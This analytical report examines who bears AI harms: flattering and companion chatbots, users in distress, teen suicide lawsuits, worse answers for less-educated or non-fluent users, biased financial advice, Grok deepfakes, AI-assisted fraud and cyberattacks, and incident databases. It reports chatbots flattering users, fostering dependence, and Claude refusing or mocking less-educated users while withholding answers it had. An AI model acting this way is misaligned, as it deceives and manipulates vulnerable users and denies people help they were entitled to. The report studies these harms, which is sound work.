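Chatbots can harm their users by agreeing with false beliefs, taking the place of friends, or giving some people worse answers than others. Chatbot users tend to be younger and better educated than the people harmed by police forecasts and credit scores, so the victims may differ too. Uğuz (2026) argues in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* that they do, because children, grieving people, isolated people and people with mental illnesses are all susceptible to attachment, whatever their race or class. In Uğuz's view, companies profit from this susceptibility because attached users stay longer.

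### How a chatbot reinforces a belief or a habit

Post-training can reward flattery, because the people who rate answers tend to like those that agree with them. Flattery does the most damage when a user mistakes it for evidence. In an invented example, a man thinks there is a 20% chance that his neighbours are spying on him. He asks a friend who would agree 80% of the time if they were spying and 20% of the time if they weren't. If she agrees, he should raise his estimate to 50%. A chatbot that agrees 70% of the time either way gives him no information. But if he trusts it as he trusts his friend, he will reach 50% after it agrees once and 80% after it agrees twice.

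Friends who disagree with a user can correct him, but an AI's flattery may make him less inclined to ask them. In a three-week experiment with a census-matched US sample, people who talked to a flattering AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also grew less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

Companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, can encourage dependence more directly. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) analyses four features that might do so. The relationship has no natural end, the company can withdraw the product, the companion may act anxious about being left, and it may make the user feel protective of it. The paper calls its links between these features and harm speculative. There is some evidence that losing access to the product can harm users. AIBM (2025), a US institute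 that studies boys and men, cites reports of withdrawal-like symptoms among users when a service shut down.

### OpenAI's count of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT, with some overlap between these two groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, calculated that the suicide figure represents more than a million people a week.

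Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose 500 in every million users are planning suicide. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would report 450 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. The total, 0.145% of users, is close to OpenAI's figure but nearly three times the true rate in this example, 0.05%. Software that missed many cases would produce an estimate that was too low. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change significantly.

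The estimates also count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of them would have been suicidal or psychotic even if they had never used it, and some may have received useful help. OpenAI gave no breakdown by age, sex or country, so nobody can calculate a burden ratio from these numbers.

In OpenAI's tests on over 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. On suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians who compared the new version with the older GPT-4o counted 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results suggest that a vulnerable person's risk in 2025 depended a good deal on the month they used the app.

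### Teenagers and the lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship. Other families also sued. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. In January 2026, it and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the suits, including Garcia's, so no jury will decide whether the chatbots caused those deaths.

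In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. Financial Times' *AI companions are not your child's friend* recounts his father's testimony to Congress that ChatGPT had started as a homework helper and turned into a "suicide coach". OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. It has also promised better protection for teenagers, and Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a plan to send conversations that show acute distress to OpenAI's slower reasoning models, which apply safety rules more consistently. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions.

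Lawsuits can show in detail what a chatbot wrote to one person, but they are weak evidence of who suffers most. Parents search a dead child's phone and have a strong reason to sue. An isolated man of 50 may have nobody to read his messages after he dies, so court records probably make the harm look more concentrated among teenagers than it is.

### Which studies can show cause

Some of the users at greatest risk are people with mental illnesses. According to Uğuz, a study from Aarhus University in Denmark suggests that chatbots may aggravate their delusions, mania, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist may see a patient's delusion grow as he talks to a chatbot, but heavy chatbot use could be a symptom as well as a cause, because people who are becoming psychotic often seek out whatever feeds their delusions. Telling these apart would require a comparison with similar patients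 who did not use chatbots.

Surveys reach more people but have the same difficulty. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang et al., 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and analysed more than 460,000 messages that some of them had donated. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and those who did so tended to have lower well-being. The strength of the link depended on how people used the chatbots and on their offline relationships. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests that the chatbots cause the harm, and Uğuz states that intense use increases these users' loneliness. A one-time survey cannot show that, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more.

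Researchers followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who used social chatbots more later felt more emotionally isolated, and people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, which suggests influence in both directions. However, chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection.

Randomised trials can show whether chatbot use causes harm, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, offered 625 American ChatGPT users money to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. Blocking software enforced the break. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which would move a typical participant from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. This group also saw more people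 in person and spent no less time working. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. The break had no significant effect on participants' emotional state or wider well-being.

About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. Some reported asking friends or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI, which may explain part of the effect. Loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer, but the hours they spent with AI each day made no difference. This fits poorly with the view that the risk is concentrated in heavy users, which AIBM holds about companion apps. It does not refute that view, because the trial did not single out isolated or mentally ill people. Participants also knew which group they were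 in and reported their own feelings.

In trials with 3,532 people, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to control how strongly it sought a relationship with the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Zhao and colleagues cite this work among the studies that found little change in well-being over a few weeks.

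Trials of this size can detect a small average effect but would miss a rare, severe one. If chatbots caused a severe crisis in one user out of 10,000 each year, the expected number of cases would be about 0.03 in a month-long trial with 3,532 users and 80,000 a year among 800 million users. The evidence for the most serious alleged harms therefore comes from case reports, and the best causal evidence concerns much milder harms.

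### Isolated users and the rich-get-richer argument

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan base an argument on this kind of evidence in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026). According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), a blog post about the paper, they expect people who already have strong relationships to benefit socially. Someone with close friends might use a companion to rehearse a difficult conversation. Someone who is isolated, or has little access to mental health care, is more likely to use it in place of human company, and may lose social skills through lack of practice. The paper offers a framework based on earlier surveys and trials and reports no new experiment, so its argument depends on the quality of those studies.

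This pattern has a precedent in home internet access rather than in scoring systems. In 1998, Robert Kraut and colleagues reported small increases in loneliness and depression among new internet users. Most of these effects had faded when they followed up with the same households. In a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. If chatbots follow the same course, the average harm that Zhao and colleagues measured could disappear while the gap between connected and isolated users remains.

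Some isolated users say that chatbots help them a great deal. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika, a companion app, for at least a month. About 90% were lonely, and 30 of them, or 3%, volunteered that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A systematic review summarised by Singapore Management University lists emotional support, enjoyment and personal development as benefits of companions, and dependence and the displacement of human relationships as risks. At a children's summit on AI, many participants wanted AI to support their mental health and valued a listener who would not judge them.

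Maples and colleagues could not determine how many of the 30 users would have recovered anyway. Their sample also left out people who gave up on Replika within a month, some of whom may have quit because it made them feel worse. Even so, the reports are a reason to doubt that barring vulnerable people from companion chatbots would always protect them, since those with no friend or therapist to call might be left with no support.

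### Worse answers for some users

A calm and well-adjusted user can also be worse off if the chatbot gives her a poorer answer than it would give someone else. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of invented users before 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3-8B, all now old. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or weak English, and the drop was largest when it described both.

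Claude also refused almost 11% of the questions from less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less-educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. It had answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it was withholding information it had. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise in refusals.

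Here, explaining the user's circumstances made the chatbot's answers worse, although credit scoring had suggested that an explanation could make up for having little data about her. But the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves that way. The result matters more for chatbots that remember details about users between conversations.

Newer research suggests that users can get worse answers because of how they write. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took about 174,000 real requests for help with writing, produced 190,911 versions at different levels of English fluency, and gave them to 34 open models. The models mirrored the user's vocabulary and the way the request was organised, though not spelling mistakes, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. Someone who needs help with a cover letter because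 her English is weak would then get a worse letter. An employer's model may mark her down for it, so two systems could penalise her for the same trait.

The quality of an answer can also depend on the subject of the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. It also reports that models recall facts about poorer countries less well and that their recommendations underrepresent disadvantaged places, for example by leaving out restaurants in poor neighbourhoods.

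### Financial advice to Indian personas

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) reports a paired audit of financial advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All 31,734 prompts made the same request but varied the person's sex, caste, age, education, employment and place. The model gave advice and estimated the person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following it. The prompts did not include how much money anyone had, so every figure is the model's guess.

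| Estimated total resources, in rupees | Women | Men | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice, mean | 165,400 | 264,700 | 60% |
| Before advice, median | 25,000 | 27,000 | 8% |
| After advice, mean | 263,600 | 386,900 | 47% |
| After advice, median | 100,000 | 120,000 | 20% |

The medians are much closer than the means because the largest gaps come from a minority of profiles, especially those of older people. For a typical profile, the model assigned men and women nearly the same starting amount but projected that men would benefit more from the advice.

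In a second set of prompts that also stated caste, GPT-4o gave lower estimates for people from groups that Indian law classes as disadvantaged. Its estimates after advice were 72,600 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes, 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,100 lower for Scheduled Tribes than for the "General" category, which covers people outside those groups. Profiles with no stated caste got about the same estimates as the General category.

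In a third set of prompts, which named one of 777 districts, the men's average advantage before advice shrank to 2.5%. Mahajan concludes that the model relies less on sex when it knows where someone lives, but age is a more likely explanation for much of the change. The other two sets covered ages from 18 to 70. The third had 23,310 prompts, exactly enough to combine the 777 districts with five education levels, three employment categories and two sexes at a single age. (The paper describes the caste profiles as having a single age too, but its counts are inconsistent with that.) The profiles in the district set were all young, and the gap between men and women was largest among the old. Isolating the effect of location would require comparing people of the same age with and without a district.

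A low estimate of a woman's wealth may be a fair guess, since Indian women do own less on average. The harm comes from the advice based on it. A separate AI model compared the paired answers and judged that those for men more often discussed investing, entrepreneurship and property, while those for women more often discussed cautious saving, self-help groups and work from home. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of a sample of its judgments, but simple keyword counts showed little difference in the topics covered. The audit tested one ageing model with labels that most users would never type, and Mahajan warns against treating the results as universal.

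Research on other models suggests smaller gaps. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) reports that Richard Foltyn and Jonna Olsson found that 33 models advised women to put a smaller share of their savings into stocks than men, by an average of 1.8 percentage points. If stocks return 4 percentage points a year more than the alternative, a woman who saved a fixed amount every year for 40 years would end up with about 2% less than a man who saved the same amount. The same article describes an August 2026 study by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues, who collected prompts from 1,000 American adults, simulated what would happen if people followed the advice for life, and found that most would make better decisions than they do now. A chatbot can therefore give women slightly worse advice than men and still leave most women better off than without it.

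### Age, isolation and illness, or race and class?

The evidence supports Uğuz's claim more strongly for psychological harm than for poor answers. Reported deaths and breakdowns involve teenagers, isolated people and people with mental illnesses, groups that studies of credit scoring and predictive policing seldom singled out. Users with less education or weaker English got poorer answers, as did women and lower-caste people in India, which is much closer to the pattern of earlier algorithmic harms.

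The two sets of people also overlap, because poverty is associated with isolation, mental illness and poor access to care. In an invented example of how this overlap can carry the old pattern forward, poor people make up 20% of a population, and 20% of them are isolated, compared with 10% of everyone else. Isolated people are five times as likely as others to be harmed by a chatbot. The burden ratio is then 3.4 for isolated people and 1.2 for poor people. If poor people use chatbots half as much as everyone else, their ratio falls to 0.7, while the ratio for isolated people stays above 3. Isolation can therefore predict harm strongly even when poverty predicts it weakly or in the wrong direction.

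The racial pattern could differ even more from that of earlier algorithmic harms. In US death records, men account for about four-fifths of suicides, and rates are higher among Native American and white people than among Black and Hispanic people. If chatbots raised everyone's existing risk by the same proportion, most of the additional deaths would be among white men, a group that earlier systems generally treated well. Native Americans, whose average credit scores are among the lowest, would fare badly under both earlier systems and chatbots. But the proportional increase could be larger for people who cannot afford a therapist or whose language the safeguards handle poorly. OpenAI could test this by publishing its weekly estimates by age group, country and language, along with how often ChatGPT responded badly in each.

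## People harmed by AI that others use

When a stranger uses AI to turn a woman's photograph into a sexual image, she has not chosen to use AI, and no institution is making a decision about her. Biased records and sparse data explain little about such cases. The model may do exactly what its user wants, and who gets hurt depends mostly on whom the user targets.

### When reaching a victim becomes cheap

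An offender who wants money has a reason to go after target *i* when

$$p_i \times G_i > c$$

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* is what the offender gains if it does, and *c* is the cost of trying. A language model can raise *p* by making a message more convincing, but its larger effect may be on *c*.

In an invented example, a fraudster spends €200 worth of time on each target, and one target in 50 pays. To profit, he has to take more than €10,000 from each person who pays, so he targets people with savings. If a chatbot writes the messages and cuts the cost to €10 per target, anyone with more than €500 is worth targeting. In a country where 30% of adults have over €10,000 and 80% have over €500, the share of adults worth targeting rises from 30% to 80%, and everyone added is poorer than the original 30%.

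When AI makes a crime easier to attempt, the crime should spread to people with less money or fame. Earlier victims remain at risk, and criminals can now approach them more often. But offenders who only have time for a few victims will keep choosing the richest, so AI will increase how much they steal without changing the kind of people they rob.

### Sexual images made without consent

Early deepfake software needed many pictures of a face, which made film stars the easiest targets. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a 2019 study which found that all the content on the five most popular websites for pornographic deepfakes targeted women. Entertainers were the targets in 99% of cases on such sites.

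This abuse has since become much easier to commit. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that an offender used to take: find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and post it somewhere else. On the social network X, a user can now do all of this with a single reply asking the chatbot Grok to edit the photograph in a post. Grok publishes the result in the same thread.

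xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok in December 2025. On December 31, Elon Musk, who owns xAI and X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The New York Times (2026) cautiously estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

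The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit organisation, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images over a slightly longer period, including 23,000 of children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so the figure for children must be based on about 100 images. The total may be too high because, as *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out, the researchers did not examine users' requests or the original pictures, some of which may already have been sexual.

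In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used an AI model to classify 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. Of the people shown in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, 81% appeared to be women. Women make up about half of the population, so their burden ratio is about 1.6 out of a possible 2. In the full sample, the median apparent age was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure. Of the requesters whose profile picture showed a face, 83% appeared to be men.

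In January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers, then added technical restrictions on undressing real people. According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by mid-January fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half, but Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures.

Fontana and colleagues collected their data after these restrictions, in February and March. They examined 50,041 public conversations in which Grok had made an image and confirmed 1,526 in which a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a person and got one. About 81% of the targets looked female. Content creators made up 25% of the targets, celebrities 24% and private individuals 23%. The figure for private individuals is unreliable because the AI model that sorted people into these roles agreed with human reviewers only 52%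 of the time. The researchers think the true share is higher, but it could also be lower.

The 1,526 requests came from 839 users, and nine of those users made a fifth of the requests. The preferences of so few people can affect who is harmed, and banning a few accounts could reduce the number of victims, which is rarely true of a biased scoring formula.

As in 2019, the victims are mostly women, but far fewer of them seem to be famous. The comparison is rough because the 2019 study covered videos on pornography sites, while the later studies covered pictures on a general social network.

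### A survey in which men report as much abuse as women

By contrast, men and women reported similar rates of image-based sexual abuse in a mid-2023 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, conducted before Grok existed (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*). In the survey, 22.7% of men and 22.3% of women said that someone had taken, faked, stolen or shared a sexual image of them without consent, or threatened to share one. More men than women said that someone had digitally altered an image of them (9.4% compared with 6.6%).

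Part of the explanation is that the survey counted people and the studies of Grok counted images. In the sample taken by Fontana and colleagues, users targeted Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney 28 times each, but a survey would count each woman once. Respondents can also report only the images they know about. Some of the men's cases seem to have been milder, too. One Australian described soldiers "having a laugh", and men were more likely than women to find the experience funny or flattering.

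Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health. The burden ratio based on all victims is about 1 for each sex, but the ratio based only on victims with such damage is roughly 1.25 for women and 0.75 for men.

Other differences were larger than the one between men and women. LGBTQ+ respondents reported abuse at nearly twice the rate of others (38.5% versus 20.5%), and people under 35 at about twice the rate of older people. The rate was 30% in Mexico and 14% in Poland. In South Korea, 24% of women and 14% of men reported abuse, whereas in Belgium men reported it at a higher rate than women. Neither the published results nor the studies of Grok break victims down by income.

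The survey also suggests how AI may have changed who is at risk. Almost half of the offenders were current or former partners, who are the most likely to have a real sexual image or the chance to take one. But an offender with an editing tool needs only an ordinary photograph, so people who never took or sent an intimate picture have lost the partial protection they once had against this kind of abuse.

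### Schoolchildren

The same change has occurred in schools. In 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a "nudification" app on social media photographs of more than 30 female classmates. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) recounts the case and reports an autumn 2025 survey of 1,314 American teenagers, in which 11% of boys and 4% of girls said they had made sexual content with AI. It also cites a survey by Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, in which 6% of young people said they had been targets of deepfake nudes.

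In *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents*, a study from before deepfake tools spread, 6.5% of adolescents said somebody had shared sexual pictures of them without consent. The rate was 7.4% for girls and 4.8% for boys, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thorn's figure for deepfakes is about as large, so deepfakes may have added a second group of victims of similar size, unless they mostly affect the same children.

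*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) gives a much higher estimate. Of 557 American teenagers, 36% said that someone had made a sexualized AI image of them without consent, and 55% said they had made at least one themselves. Common Sense Media found that 8% had made one. Both surveys aimed to be nationally representative and covered the same ages, so the gap, which nobody has yet explained, probably comes from how the surveys worded their questions or recruited teenagers. For now, American estimates of how many teenagers are victims differ by a factor of six.

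Evidence from other countries is thinner. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) warns of a rapid rise in sexualised images of children. According to a summary of UNICEF's findings by the US law firm Sauder Schelkopf (2026), at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year, and in some countries as many as one child in 25 was affected.

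How much victims lose depends on how adults respond. Common Sense Media describes a middle school in Louisiana that expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends. At Westfield, only one of the boys was suspended, and the girls had to keep attending classes with the others.

### Fraud: many younger victims, larger losses for older ones

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs a centre where Americans report internet crime. In 2025 the centre began to mark complaints that mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) breaks these complaints down by age, and the table compares them with all other complaints.

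| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Mention AI | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 22,364 | 986,233 |
| Total losses | $0.9 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Share of complaints from people aged 60 or over | 14% | 20% |
| Share of losses borne by people aged 60 or over | 39% | 37% |
| Average loss, aged 60 or over | $112,000 | $37,000 |
| Average loss, everyone else | $28,000 | $16,000 |

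People aged 60 or over make up about 24% of the US population, so their burden ratio in complaints that mention AI is about 0.6 by number of victims and 1.6 by money lost. Both ratios may be somewhat too low, because more than a fifth of all complainants gave no age.

The large average losses don't show that AI makes fraud more effective against older people. Investment fraud takes far more from each victim than most other kinds, and it makes up 19% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment fraud complaints, the difference in average loss is much smaller, at about $145,000 for those that mention AI and $117,000 for those that don't. Cloned voices get a great deal of publicity but account for little of the recorded losses. Victims lost just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller may imitate a relative in trouble, compared with $632 million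 in investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI.

The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that refers to AI, so it would presumably cover a bogus trading app that only claimed to use AI. It also misses victims who never realised that a chatbot had written to them. Americans lost more than $8 billion to investment fraud in total, and the FBI takes the gap between that and the $632 million labelled as AI-related as a sign that many victims don't notice the AI. The gap could also mean that most of these frauds didn't involve AI.

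The FBI does not record victims' income, so the closest substitute is a comparison of states. Across all internet crime, California lost about $93 per resident and Mississippi, one of the poorest states, about $26. The average loss per complaint was also twice as large in California. But West Virginia, another poor state, lost $52 per resident, more than Illinois. Richer states generally lose more, as one would expect if offenders target people with money. Still, a $15,000 loss may do more damage in Mississippi than a $30,000 loss does in California.

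So far, AI does not seem to have changed much about who loses money to online crime. In 2024 people over 60 lost $4.9 billion of the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported, according to FBI figures reproduced by the writer Molly White. Their share rose from 29% that year to 37% in 2025, and their losses rose by $2.9 billion. But older people reported only $0.35 billion in losses in complaints that mentioned AI, so AI explains at most an eighth of the increase, unless victims often failed to recognise it.

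For some crimes, the money lost is a poor guide to who is harmed. In sextortion, an offender threatens to publish intimate pictures, which may now be fake. Of the victims who gave the FBI their age, 52% were under 30, but they lost only 19% of the money. Few of them had much to pay, and the harm is mostly fear and shame.

Complaints also leave out some people hurt by the fraud industry. The FBI reports that the gangs behind many cryptocurrency investment scams operate from Southeast Asia and force trafficking victims to write to the targets. Chatbots could reduce the demand for forced workers, or the gangs could use both to reach more people.

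### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks rose more sharply in autumn 2026. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). AI is a suspected factor in many of the breaches. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

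The inequality at the start of this section gives a reason to expect small organisations to suffer more than before. Suppose a successful attack on a bank yields €1 million, but only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so an attempt is worth €1,000 on average. A successful attack on a dental practice yields €20,000, and one attempt in 50 succeeds, so an attempt is worth €400. If each attempt costs €600, only the bank is worth attacking. If each costs €50, both are, and there are far more dental practices than banks.

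Consistent with this account, the British centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Organisations without security staff, many of them small, are less likely to follow such practice. The FBI's warning, by contrast, concerns power, water and similar services, where an attack could affect a great many people at once. The British, Japanese and American figures count attacks or reports and don't record the size of the organisations attacked, so they can't show which of these effects is larger. The Japanese count may also overstate the number of separate attacks, because a break-in at one supplier can lead many of its clients to file reports.

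Figures from 2025 provide a weak baseline. The groups that Americans reported most often for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, mainly hit manufacturing, healthcare and government. The FBI recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints with losses of $32 million, an average of about $9,000, but that total usually leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs. It also leaves out harm to patients whose operations hospitals postponed. Only 144 of about 10,000 complaints about ransomware, data breaches and similar intrusions mentioned AI. Victims usually see the damage and not the tools, so this count is a poor measure of how often attackers used AI.

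So far the evidence supports the claim that the number of victims has grown more clearly than the claim that different people are being harmed. Regulators could test the prediction about small organisations by publishing breach reports by number of employees, along with the number of clients whose data leaked. The number of clients matters because they bear much of the loss and had no say in the organisation's security. Patients and schoolchildren can rarely choose a provider for its security, and poor people who depend on one clinic or benefits office have the least choice.

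### What incident databases collect

Researchers often use incident databases to study these harms together. The best known is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Volunteer editors review the submissions and group those about the same event. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues) reports that the database held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports by January 2025. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 it had more than 1,600 entries, while a separate monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses language models to find cases in international news, listed more than 17,000.

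The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Incident Tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's cases. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates it for 13 types of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* states that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other. One incident can count under several types of harm, so the totals overlap.

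These records do show that the kinds of harm have changed. The tracker's designers took ten of its 13 types of harm from an older classification and added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. Rao and colleagues found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents in the database. Software developers and academic researchers had paid less attention to these risks in their own lists, probably because these risks depend on how people choose to use a model.

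Incident counts, however, are a poor measure of the number of victims. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) treats about 3 million images as one incident. OECD's monitor has at least one other entry for the same episode, *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026). An invented citation in a single court filing could also count as one incident. The MIT tracker's designers acknowledge that it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

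News coverage adds another bias, because journalists report what is new, shocking or nearby. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to notice and submit their articles. A deepfake of an American actress will probably get dozens of articles in English, while a cloned-voice fraud in Hausa may get none. Refused loans and slightly worse medical advice also go unreported, since the person affected rarely knows there is anything to report.

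Some victims tell no one even when they know they have been harmed. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, 31% of victims had told nobody. Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* found that a fifth of American minors who had experienced an online sexual interaction told no one. UN News' *One in five children in 21 nations faced tech-facilitated sexual abuse* (2026) reports that children who kept quiet about such abuse most often did so because they did not know whom to tell.

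Rowe and colleagues tried to avoid relying on press reports by analysing 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI. They found growing complaints about problems that rarely make the news, such as agents leaking private information and grief at losing an AI companion. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the posts are biased in a different way from press reports.

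### How under-reporting distorts a burden ratio

If each group's cases reach a database at a different rate, the recorded burden ratio is

$$R_{\text{recorded}} = R_{\text{true}} \times \frac{r_g}{\bar r}$$

where *r_g* is the share of the group's harm that gets recorded and *r̄* is the share of everyone's harm that does. In an invented country, group A speaks a minority language and makes up a quarter of the population.

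| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 25% | 75% |
| True share of harm | 40% | 60% |
| True burden ratio | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Share of its harm that gets recorded | 5% | 20% |
| Share of recorded harm | 14% | 86% |
| Recorded burden ratio | 0.57 | 1.14 |

Group A suffers twice as much harm per person as group B, but in the database it appears to suffer half as much. Collecting more cases in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

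A single correction for everyone doesn't help either. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* adjusts the FBI's figures for unreported crimes. Its estimates for total losses, cryptocurrency fraud and AI-enabled fraud are all about seven times the FBI's, so cryptocurrency's share of the losses does not change. Applying the same factor to every age group would leave their burden ratios unchanged too.

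Correcting the ratios requires a separate reporting rate for each group, and a modest difference between the rates can matter. Suppose Americans aged 60 or over were half as likely as younger people to report AI-related fraud to the FBI, perhaps out of embarrassment, and that unreported losses were on average as large as reported ones. Their share of the victims would rise from 14% to about 25%, roughly their share of the population, and their share of the losses from 39% to 57%.

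## Agents that act for people

Unlike fraud and deepfakes, which require somebody who means harm, an AI agent can cost people money or damage their property even when everybody involved means well. A chatbot can recommend a share, but an agent can also buy it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) attributes the difference to tools, which are functions that let a language model send an email, click through a website, edit a database or transfer money.

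An agent may place the wrong order, delete the wrong file or send a mistaken message before anyone checks its work, whereas a chatbot's user can read an answer before acting on it. An agent's mistakes can therefore affect more people directly. The user may pay for something she didn't want. The other side of the deal, such as a shop or a landlord, may lose a sale or sell below cost. An agent may also expose the medical records of people who had no part in the deal.

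### One purchase from instruction to payment

Researchers at Microsoft built a simulated market in which agents do all the buying and selling (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). It has up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent receives a request, searches the listings, messages businesses, collects their proposals and pays for one.

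The researchers scored each purchase by what the customer gained:

$$U = V \times F - P$$

Here *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value of a correct order, *V*, is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants dishes that cost €20 on average, at a restaurant with parking. A correct order at €18 gains her €22, but a €15 order from a restaurant without parking loses her €15.

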